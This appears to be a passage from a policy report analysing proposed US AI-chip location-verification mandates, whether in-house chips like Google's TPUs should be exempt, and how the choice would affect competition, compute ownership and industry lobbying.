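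The BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of European medical societies, was still arguing for the amendment in June 2026. If the EU adopts it, the condition will disappear before anyone can observe its effects, so lawmakers who copied the condition into a chip law would have no evidence of how it works in practice. If Cobbaert and Zima's numbers are right, the lost tests suggest that chip companies may stop selling low-volume products when the fixed cost of complying rises, and that customers won't always be able to replace those products with something made in-house.

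### How large the burden had to be

The burden on sellers was about a third of the price in cannabis, and perhaps in trucking, but most companies did not change how they worked. Washington's cannabis tax accounted for about 12 percentage points of a 94% integrated share, and the end of trucking regulation shifted less than 4 percentage points of long-haul miles. The tax did change some decisions, since cultivators in Washington reported that they could not afford to stay out of manufacturing under it.

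Neither case shows how small a burden could be and still have an effect, because each had only one level of tax or regulation before it ended. The best evidence would come from the nine American states with ordinary gross receipts taxes, which businesses pay on their total revenue. Those rates are often below 1%, close to the gap that a mandate might create for Nvidia. But Hansen and colleagues describe their study of the 25% cannabis tax as the first to measure how any gross receipts tax affects integration.

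A rough estimate from the Washington figure assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the burden. Since a 33% burden moved the integrated share by 12.1 points, each 1% would move it by about 0.36 points. A company without its own chip would need to compare the fixed cost of designing one with the compliance cost it would avoid. The last column of the table assumes that a design costs $500 million and that the resulting chip is otherwise as good and as cheap as the one the company would have bought.

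| Cost gap | Change in integrated share at Washington's rate | Purchases needed to repay a $500 million design |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | $50 billion |
| 5% | 1.8 points | $10 billion |
| 20% | 7.3 points | $2.5 billion |
| 33% | 12.1 points | $1.5 billion |

At a 1% gap, the Washington rate gives almost the same result as the previous section's largest estimate for Nvidia, in which the in-house share rises from 25% to about 25.3%. The two methods share only the assumption that small costs have small effects, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. If the effect is instead proportional to the existing in-house share, as the elasticity in Hansen and colleagues' study implies, a 25% share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

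The true effect could also be larger. Hansen and colleagues think their estimates are probably lower than what a broad tax would cause elsewhere, partly because so much cannabis production was already integrated. The large cloud companies have more room to change, since they still buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips every quarter and could replace some of them with chips from their existing in-house programmes.

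At a 1% gap, the threshold in the purchases column is $50 billion. Only a hyperscaler is likely to spend that much on one generation of chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft already design their own. The exemption might therefore affect how many chips their existing programmes make, but it would hardly ever be the reason to start one. At a 20% gap, the threshold falls to $2.5 billion, which a large neocloud could reach. But a buyer would face a gap that large only on a startup's chips, and the easiest way to avoid it would be to buy from Nvidia.

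## Effects on control of frontier computing power

The long-run effect of an exemption depends on who designs AI chips and who owns them. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, while a handful of American cloud and internet companies own most of that power. Google is the only company near the top in both design and ownership.

### Who designs the chips

To compare chips, the research organisation Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An Ironwood TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. By this measure Nvidia designed 62.5% of the computing power that the major chip designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Amazon had 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and the Chinese company Huawei 3.2%. At these shares, a mandate that applied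 only when chips were sold would leave out the 30% of new computing power that Google and Amazon designed, except for any chips they sold to others.

Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. It leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's chips because those companies make far fewer of them.

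Google's share is probably growing. It was about 22% in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, when Broadcom delivered roughly 800,000 TPUs. If everyone else's shipments grew by a fifth over the same period, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue did between its last two reported quarters, Google's share would have reached about 36%. This is a rough guess, because the companies' quarters cover different months and Nvidia's newest chips may provide more computing power per dollar.

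Peak speed is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. A second Epoch AI index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents with long histories in memory. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of this capacity and Google's Ironwood about 14%, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Blackwell's share of peak computing power was only 50%. The index ignores differences in software, and in a check with the Kimi K3 model, one Blackwell chip produced about half the predicted output. Still, Nvidia's lead seems larger in serving agents than in training models, where H100-equivalents are most accurate.

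### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers, among which it counts Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This increase occurred with no mandate in force.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of those come from TPUs. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over a million for Oracle. Microsoft's share in the table is the five companies' combined 71% minus the other four companies' shares.

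| Company | Designed (shipments, April–June 2026) | Owned (total stock, end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Not listed |
| Google | 25.4% | About 25% |
| Amazon | 4.6% | About 12% |
| AMD | 4.1% | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Too few to track | About 17% |
| Meta | Too few to track | About 11% |
| Oracle | None | About 5% |

Google's two figures are close by coincidence, since the first covers three months and the second covers several years. Google also owns about a million H100-equivalents of other companies' chips. The other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, so a cost added to Nvidia's chips would affect most of the computing power they own.

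Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud as the cloud's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware but use a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI. Together with Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, the three used about 6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of the world's total.

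An exemption would affect these developers differently. DeepMind trains Gemini on TPUs, which would be exempt. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which all rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic is somewhere in between, because it rents mainly from Google and Amazon and uses their chips as well as Nvidia's.

### How far "in-house" still describes these chips

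Google's TPU is becoming a merchant chip. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* lists three ways Google earns money from it: renting TPUs out in its own cloud, selling them directly for customers' data centres, and selling them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that the business had over 100 significant TPU customers.

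Outside sales are still small next to what Google keeps. Google called TPU systems a meaningful contributor to its cloud revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no figure. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had earlier said that only a small percentage of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements would come by the end of 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts sales of 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, according to ServerNews. The bank expects $108 billion of TPU revenue in 2028, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to late October 2026.

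Anthropic is the largest known TPU customer. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, reports that Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. The S-1 also lists $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud, without giving the TPU share. A mandate that applied only to sold chips might miss the leased ones, although a company that leases a whole system for five years may control it much as a buyer would. The EU's term "making available on the market" would probably cover leased chips, because it includes supply for use.

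Meta's deal with Google was a rental, according to The Decoder. Oracle announced in October that it would offer TPUs from 2027, the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. Parekh, citing The Information, adds that Oracle is buying the chips. OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is less certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* and the Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), a Bloomberg report, each rely on one unnamed person. Bloomberg's source said the terms were not final. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

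Amazon has not gone as far with Trainium. It rents the chips out through its cloud, and Anthropic is a major user. GO Markets, a broker, reports that Amazon's chip business now brings in more than $20 billion a year at its current rate, but this includes general-purpose processors and networking chips as well as Trainium. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to other companies in future.

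Microsoft's Maia still fits the "in-house" label best. Microsoft makes few Maia chips, and analysts cited by ServerNews put Amazon ahead of Microsoft in supplying AI chips to outside customers. Microsoft would therefore be the least likely to lose an exemption.

### The penalty on a first outside sale

These outside deals matter because an exemption for in-house chips needs a rule for when a chip stops counting as in-house. If chips lost the exemption only when sold, Google would pay the compliance cost only on the TPUs it sold, and a sale would be worth making as long as its profit exceeded that cost.

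Another wording would exempt a chip design only while its owner used it solely in its own data centres. This is harsher, because the first sale would end the exemption for the whole design, including the chips that Google kept. Suppose Google keeps *N* chips and sells *q*. It earns a margin *m* on each sold chip, and compliance costs *c* on every chip of that design. Selling pays only if

*qm* > *c*(*N* + *q*)

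which means that sales have to exceed

*q* = *N* × *c* / (*m* − *c*)

The table uses Morgan Stanley's 30% margin for TPUs and assumes that Google keeps 3 million chips, close to a year's output at the latest pace. It leaves out the fixed cost of engineering.

| Compliance cost (share of chip price) | Sales needed, as a share of kept chips | Sales needed if Google keeps 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 103,000 |
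| 5% | 20% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.5 million |
| 20% | 200% | 6 million |

A 1% penalty would not stop Google from selling TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000, which is already about four times the number Google would need to sell to offset the penalty. At 5%, that deal alone would lose money. A software location check is unlikely to impose a penalty that large, though a feature that slowed the chip might.

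The penalty would probably be a bigger problem for a company that has not yet started selling chips. If Amazon kept 500,000 Trainium chips of one design and tried to sell its first 5,000, it would lose money even at a 1% cost, because it would need to sell about 17,000 to break even. A company that expects large sales later might accept the loss, but one that only wants to find out whether anyone will buy its chip might decide not to sell.

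Companies could also get around this wording by selling one chip design and keeping another in-house. Google's eighth-generation TPU comes in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. If Google sold only the 8i, the 8t would remain exempt. Selling only one version is already difficult for this generation, since Oracle plans to offer both.

Either wording would encourage Google to keep more TPUs in its own cloud. Customers who wanted TPUs would then have to rent them from Google. Oracle or a neocloud such as Fluidstack, which runs TPUs in its data centres, would have fewer alternatives to Nvidia. The exemption would therefore protect Google's cloud from rivals that want TPUs, and Nvidia from competition in chip sales.

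### Startups, neoclouds and AI labs

A chip startup that could not spread the fixed cost over enough sales, as in the $60 million example, could avoid the mandate by designing chips for a hyperscaler instead of selling its own. Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek already do this kind of work with Google, and smaller Taiwanese design houses such as Alchip and Global Unichip do similar work. The startup's engineers would still be competing with Nvidia, but this would do little for competition among merchant chips because neoclouds could not buy the chips they designed.

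Nvidia has good reason to protect neoclouds from the cost of the mandates. I/O Fund, an investment research site, quotes Nvidia's management as saying that neoclouds, startups, governments and other customers outside the largest clouds make up about half of its business and are growing 100% a year. If neoclouds lost business to the hyperscalers, Nvidia would depend more on buyers that design competing chips. It might absorb the neoclouds' share of the cost even if it could pass it on.

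The cost to AI labs is large in dollars but small relative to their spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026. If it spent all of that on Nvidia chips and the price rose by 0.6%, the highest estimate in the section on buyers, it would pay an extra $300 million a year. Google DeepMind would pay nothing extra on its TPUs. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace it grows 0.6% in about a day and a half.

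The gap would matter more if it widened, and it could, because the leading labs may take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded faster than the industry in 2025, when the total stock of AI computing power tripled. Labs of that size can also avoid the cost as Google can, by designing their own chips. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled a chip designed with Broadcom, which it plans to deploy by the end of the year. An exemption would cover that chip if OpenAI kept it for its own use. The exemption therefore favours companies large enough to design their own chips, including the largest labs, over smaller labs that rent whatever chips are available.

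### Whether a burden on Nvidia would help competition

One can reasonably argue that the exemption would do some good. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, and a small handicap that moved some of its orders to Google and Amazon would spread chip design more widely. People who worry about one company supplying most of the world's AI hardware might welcome that, even if it also helped the cloud companies.

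The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. Based on shares for April to June 2026, the index for chip design is about 4,600, and American merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If one percentage point of the market moved from Nvidia to Google, the index would fall by about 72.

Ownership could become more concentrated while chip design becomes less so. If one percentage point of the world's computing power moved from small clouds to Google, the ownership concentration index would rise by about 50. When Google replaces its own Nvidia chips with TPUs, design becomes less concentrated and ownership stays the same. But when a customer switches from renting Nvidia chips at a neocloud to renting TPUs from Google, Google buys more chips and the neocloud fewer, so design becomes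 less concentrated and ownership more concentrated.

The likely shift is much smaller than one point. At the 0.3 points estimated earlier for a 1% cost gap, the concentration index would fall by about 22 for chip design and rise by at most 15 for ownership. The merger guidelines treat a rise of more than 100 in a highly concentrated market as a sign that a merger may harm competition. These calculations compare peak computing power, which an antitrust court would probably not accept as a market, but they suggest that neither the benefit nor the harm would be large.

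The argument also assumes that Nvidia would bear most of the burden, but Nvidia's cost per chip would probably be the lowest of any merchant seller's. AMD's whole data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the three months to September, against $89 billion for Nvidia's in the three months to July, so the same fixed cost would take about ten times as large a share of AMD's revenue. The mandate could therefore strengthen Nvidia against other merchant sellers while slightly weakening it against in-house chips that cloud companies don't sell.

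### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have paid more attention to cloud services than to chips. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published the final decision of its investigation into cloud services. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power and about 30–40% of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry group recommended that the regulator prioritise investigations into whether the two companies should have "strategic market status", which would let it impose specific rules on them.

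In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. It aimed to finish them in about twelve months. It also opened a third investigation into whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing, and named obstacles to interoperability and the bundling of services among its concerns.

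Neither authority singled out Google, which has a much smaller share of general cloud services than Amazon or Microsoft. This complicates the competition case against an exemption, because the cloud market that the British regulator examined might become more competitive if TPUs won Google customers from those two companies. But Google already owns more AI computing power than either of them, so an exemption that helped it compete in general cloud services would also help the leader in AI hardware. An exemption would harm neoclouds either way, because they compete with all three companies.

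American findings are closer to the AI labs' position. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report from January 2025, covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The staff found that the deals required the developers to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to obtain computing power, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology. A spending commitment worth billions of dollars ties a lab to a cloud far more tightly than a 0.6% price difference would. An exemption for in-house chips would strengthen that tie if the investor could supply its own chips under the commitment, as Google and Amazon can with Anthropic.

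Nvidia has also faced antitrust scrutiny, with fewer results so far in the West. News reports in 2024 described a US Justice Department inquiry, but it has not led to a published finding like those on the cloud providers. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The announcement is weak evidence about competition because it came during trade talks between China and the United States.

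## Who lobbies for and against equal treatment

Companies have a reason to lobby over a mandate's wording whenever it changes their costs relative to their rivals'. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can help companies in ways that markets don't, such as keeping out new competitors or holding back substitute products. Butter producers, for instance, want rules against margarine.

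Stigler expected small groups with a lot at stake to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a rule takes $10 each from 100 million people and gives $100 million each to ten companies, the companies will hire lobbyists and almost nobody else will notice. He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that states where farmers had more trucks allowed heavier loads.

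Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas applied similar reasoning to competitors within an industry. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), they studied American workplace-safety and environmental rules and concluded that some companies profited because the rules hurt their competitors more. A rule can cost one company more than another, and an agency can enforce it more strictly against some companies than others. The companies that gained in their study were mostly large, unionised ones in the older industrial states of the north.

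A chip mandate could burden some companies more than others in two ways. An engineering cost of $60 million would be trivial for Nvidia but might put a startup out of business. The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department require different security mechanisms from different companies.

### What each company should want

Suppose Congress has decided to require location checks. It could cover only the chips that companies sell, cover every AI chip, or cover every AI chip but let American operators, and any others the government trusts, certify that they still have their chips. The table ranks these three rules for each kind of company, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The rankings are deduced from the costs estimated earlier, and no company has stated them.

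| Company | Sold chips only | All chips | Attestation by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chip startup | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| American neocloud | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Foreign neocloud | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI lab that rents Nvidia chips | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nvidia ranks attestation first because many of its buyers would not have to accept a tracker, and lost orders could cost it far more than the engineering would. A chip startup ranks it first because a certificate requires little or no engineering from the chip's designer. Both rank the sold-only rule last because it favors their in-house competitors.

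Google is the only company in the table that might prefer the sold-only rule. If it keeps 3 million TPUs a year and a check costs $10 per chip, extending the rule to those chips would cost Google $30 million a year. If a check instead costs 1% of the roughly $25,000 that Anthropic agreed to pay for each TPU, the total would be $750 million. But Google also wants to sell TPUs. If Morgan Stanley is right that TPU revenue will reach $108 billion in 2028, checks at 1% of the price would cost about $1.1 billion on the chips Google sells, and it might then prefer attestation too.

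Microsoft would save almost nothing from an exemption for its Maia chips, because it makes so few. It buys large numbers of Nvidia chips and competes with Google, so it should prefer a rule that covers TPUs to one that exempts both companies' chips. Amazon is somewhere between Microsoft and Google. A foreign neocloud should dislike attestation most, because attestation favours every American cloud, whichever chips it uses, while the sold-only rule favours in-house chips.

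If these rankings are right, most American companies would accept attestation, and few would spend money lobbying for an exemption for in-house chips. The companies that lose most from attestation are foreign, and they have less influence in Congress.

### The GAIN AI Act

The best record of how hyperscalers lobby on chip rules comes from a different bill, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have put American buyers ahead of some foreign ones. The Senate passed it on 9 October as part of its annual defence bill. According to Mondaq's summary of the Senate text, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy the chips first, that it had no backlog of American orders, that foreign customers were not getting better terms, and that those customers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home markets.

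Nvidia opposed the bill, saying it was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*. In the full statement, which Nvidia had sent for Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), the phrase "doomer science fiction" describes the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of Biden administration export limits. The article on the Senate vote reports it as Nvidia's description of the reasoning behind the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association also urged congressional leaders to remove the provision, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal*.

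Microsoft and Amazon took the other side, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), which carries a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Microsoft had supported the bill publicly, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic was also in favour, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Reuters could not verify the report at the time.

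Later reporting agrees with the Journal's. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that changes to the bill were well received by companies like Amazon and Microsoft, and *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, lists both as supporters. The evidence is strong for Microsoft, which spoke openly, and fairly good for Amazon, though it seems to come from unnamed people.

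Amazon's and Microsoft's motives for supporting the bill are less certain. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* attributes their support to a wish for preferential access to scarce chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), which argues against the bill, quotes executives from both companies on their shortages. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not chips. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that the bottleneck was perhaps power, and might become chips at some point. The right to buy chips first would therefore be of little immediate use to these companies, but would help later if chips became the bottleneck.

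The bill also had an immediately useful exemption. In the October 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), "trusted United States persons" would not need certain licences to send advanced chips to countries outside the restricted group. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885*, the chips had to stay under the company's ownership or control. No more than 10% of the company could ultimately belong to owners from countries of concern, and it had to submit an audit or attestation every year. investingLive (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured the exemption, which would have made it easier for them to operate abroad.

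This is the closest documented case of large clouds supporting an attestation route. The GAIN exemption depended on who controlled a chip and where it was going, so it would have helped Microsoft with Nvidia chips in Ireland as much as with its own Maia chips. It worked much like the operator's certificate in the Chip Security Act, except that it removed a licence requirement, while the certificate would replace a location check.

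Companies' interest in access to chips and easier exports explains support for the GAIN AI Act better than whether they design their own chips. The bill could have given Amazon and Microsoft, which supported it and design their own chips, an advantage over Nvidia, because a company that never sells chips to China would not have needed the certification. But Google, which had the most to gain from a handicap on Nvidia, took no position. Anthropic supported the bill without designing any chips of its own, although it uses Google's and Amazon's.

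Nvidia won when Congress left the measure out of the defence bill in December 2025. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had worked to remove it, and officials had called senior lawmakers to oppose it, according to Axios. China supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so Nvidia had far more at stake than Amazon or Microsoft. This fits Stigler's view that companies with the most at stake usually get their way.

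### Positions on the Chip Security Act

Lawmakers worried about China proposed the Chip Security Act, and the industry it would regulate opposed it, so Stigler's theory doesn't explain the act's origin. Transformer reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, were among the bodies that wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to oppose the act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

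The July 2025 draft, with its operator certificates and longer deadline, dates from the same month. The timing is consistent with industry pressure, but Transformer's account of the letter doesn't mention certificates, so we can't tell from it who asked for them. The theory may explain changes to the bill better than it explains the bill itself.

The main business support came from companies that sell tracking technology. In June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill. NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a copy of an NBC News article, names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis among the signatories. GeoComply already checks locations for companies such as the BBC and the betting company FanDuel. The signatories argued that verification would lead to more sales and faster export approvals. According to the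 article, the three named companies would probably benefit from the requirements.

The companies that supply compliance technology also have a commercial interest in equal treatment, although the article doesn't report that they asked for it. A rule that covered TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips would give them more potential customers. Allowing operators to attest to compliance would give them fewer, because an operator can sign a certificate without buying location software. Sellers and in-house producers often oppose each other in lobbying campaigns and in court cases over product standards. Makers of medical test kits, for example, campaigned for the same rules as laboratories. With chips, the suppliers of compliance technology may have a stronger interest in equal treatment than the chip sellers.

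Right-leaning advocacy groups have supported the bill on national security grounds. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorsed it in March as a way to stop smuggling, and describes it as a duty on "advanced chip manufacturers". Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) reports that in August, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to keep it in the defence bill along with two other chip measures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also supports it. These groups mostly discuss smuggling of Nvidia's chips. A group that wants strict tracking has a reason to object to the operator's certificate, but their published arguments for the bill are about whether to track chips at all.

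The White House and the technology industry opposed all three measures, according to Chalfant. The White House's opposition was a change from July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. But the industry's lobbying differed for each measure, according to a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office in July 2026.

Nvidia and AMD concentrated on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit chip sales to China and give Congress more control over export licences. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* relays a Politico report from late September that the companies wanted the administration to get the Act's provisions removed from the defence bill. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, but the article doesn't describe them.

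The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has been less prominent. The provisions it singled out for support in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) include cybersecurity information-sharing and a pilot programme for data centres in orbit, but not the Chip Security Act. The Chamber's first objection is to limits on share buybacks by defence contractors.

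Neither the NBC article nor Asianet Newsable's account of the Politico report identifies Google, Amazon or Microsoft as a supporter or opponent of the Chip Security Act. *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that the chip measures could hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres overseas. This is the journalists' assessment of the companies' interests, not a position either company has taken. A company in Microsoft's position might prefer to let a trade group object to the bill until it knows whether it can attest.

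AI labs have said more about sales to China than about chip tracking. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called shipping Nvidia's H200 chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* quotes him and reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the AI OVERWATCH Act. An export ban would protect an American lab from Chinese competitors, but Amodei gives security reasons, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

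### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Nvidia would not endorse the Chip Security Act. That position became very hard to keep in the autumn of 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. The two are not related. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer already facing allegations that it had helped send restricted chips to China.

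Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump pressed the directors to do so. Beijing denies the intelligence allegation, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. On the day the board acted, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

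The scandal came as the politics of chip exports were changing. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and their leaders promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration. Lawmakers circulated new versions of the chip measures for the defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

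On 30 November, the day before Huang's first interview with House committees, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia also promised to apply Commerce's new remote-access rule worldwide and supported writing it into law. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the company said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips can go to countries of concern and how many.

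Huang went further on 3 December, telling the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling", but he didn't mention the Chip Security Act. Nvidia now accepts tracking some of its customers but hasn't publicly accepted a law requiring it to.

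The committee was not much reassured. Its chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Reuters' explainer in The Standard suggests that Nvidia's announcement could still address some of the lawmakers' concerns. Nvidia may have been trying to show that a law was unnecessary, but it also had other reasons to act quickly, as it faced three days of questioning by Congress.

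Nvidia's policy divides cloud companies much as attestation would. Foreign neoclouds, which rank attestation last in the table, now have to use the tracker whether or not Congress passes a law, while American clouds have no new duty to use it. Foreign neoclouds that also rent out AMD's chips have no such requirement for those chips.

Nvidia's interests may therefore change. Once it has paid to track its own customers, a law that requires AMD, the startups and Google to do the same would cost it little and its competitors more. By Bartel and Thomas's reasoning, Nvidia should then stop resisting a mandate and ask for one that covers every chip. It hasn't done so publicly, and its fear of losing foreign orders may still outweigh this incentive.

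### No public request for an in-house exemption

In these letters, statements and news reports, no company asks Congress to exempt in-house chips or asks for the operator's certificate in the Chip Security Act. The closest example is the reported support of Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic for the trusted-companies clause in the GAIN AI Act. The chip startups, which should object most to a rule that covers only sold chips, aren't named on either side. They may be too small to lobby much, or may not expect the issue to arise.

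This silence is weak evidence about what companies want, because much lobbying is private. Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act became public only because people told a newspaper about it. Negotiators also swap provisions in and out of the defence bill, which makes it hard to trace a change in wording to whoever asked for it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that Congress should vote on the three chip bills separately to signal its concern. Separate votes would also show where each lawmaker stood.

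Lobbying disclosures would help only a little in identifying who supports or opposes equal treatment. US law requires companies that lobby Congress to report which issues and bills they worked on and roughly how much they spent, but not which side they took. A filing might show that Google lobbied on the Chip Security Act without showing whether it wanted TPUs covered.

Public comments are more likely to show what companies want, because a company normally has to explain what it would change. The Commerce Department is still accepting comments on its remote-access rule. Foreign neoclouds have a reason to ask for the same treatment as American clouds in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. If American clouds defend the exclusion, as they have reason to, they would have to argue that control of the chips matters more than who made them.

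## When unequal treatment is justified, and how to write a neutral rule

A law can fairly treat two chips differently if one is riskier than the other. One test of any chip mandate is therefore whether it places equal burdens on chips that pose equal risk. An H100 that Microsoft keeps in a guarded building in Ireland is about as likely to end up in China as a Maia chip in the next rack, so a rule that adds $10 to the cost of the H100 and nothing to the cost of the Maia chip fails this test. A rule that demands more from an unknown reseller in a country with active smuggling routes can pass, because the risk there is higher.

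The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) repeats a passage from 1997 that calls for "reasonable standards applicable to all producers", based on scientific criteria and on assessments of risks, costs and benefits. A rule can burden companies equally without requiring identical chip features. Google could prove that it still has its TPUs by opening its inventory to surprise inspections, while a neocloud could prove the same by having its chips answer pings. If both methods give a government similar assurance at a similar cost per chip, neither company has an advantage.

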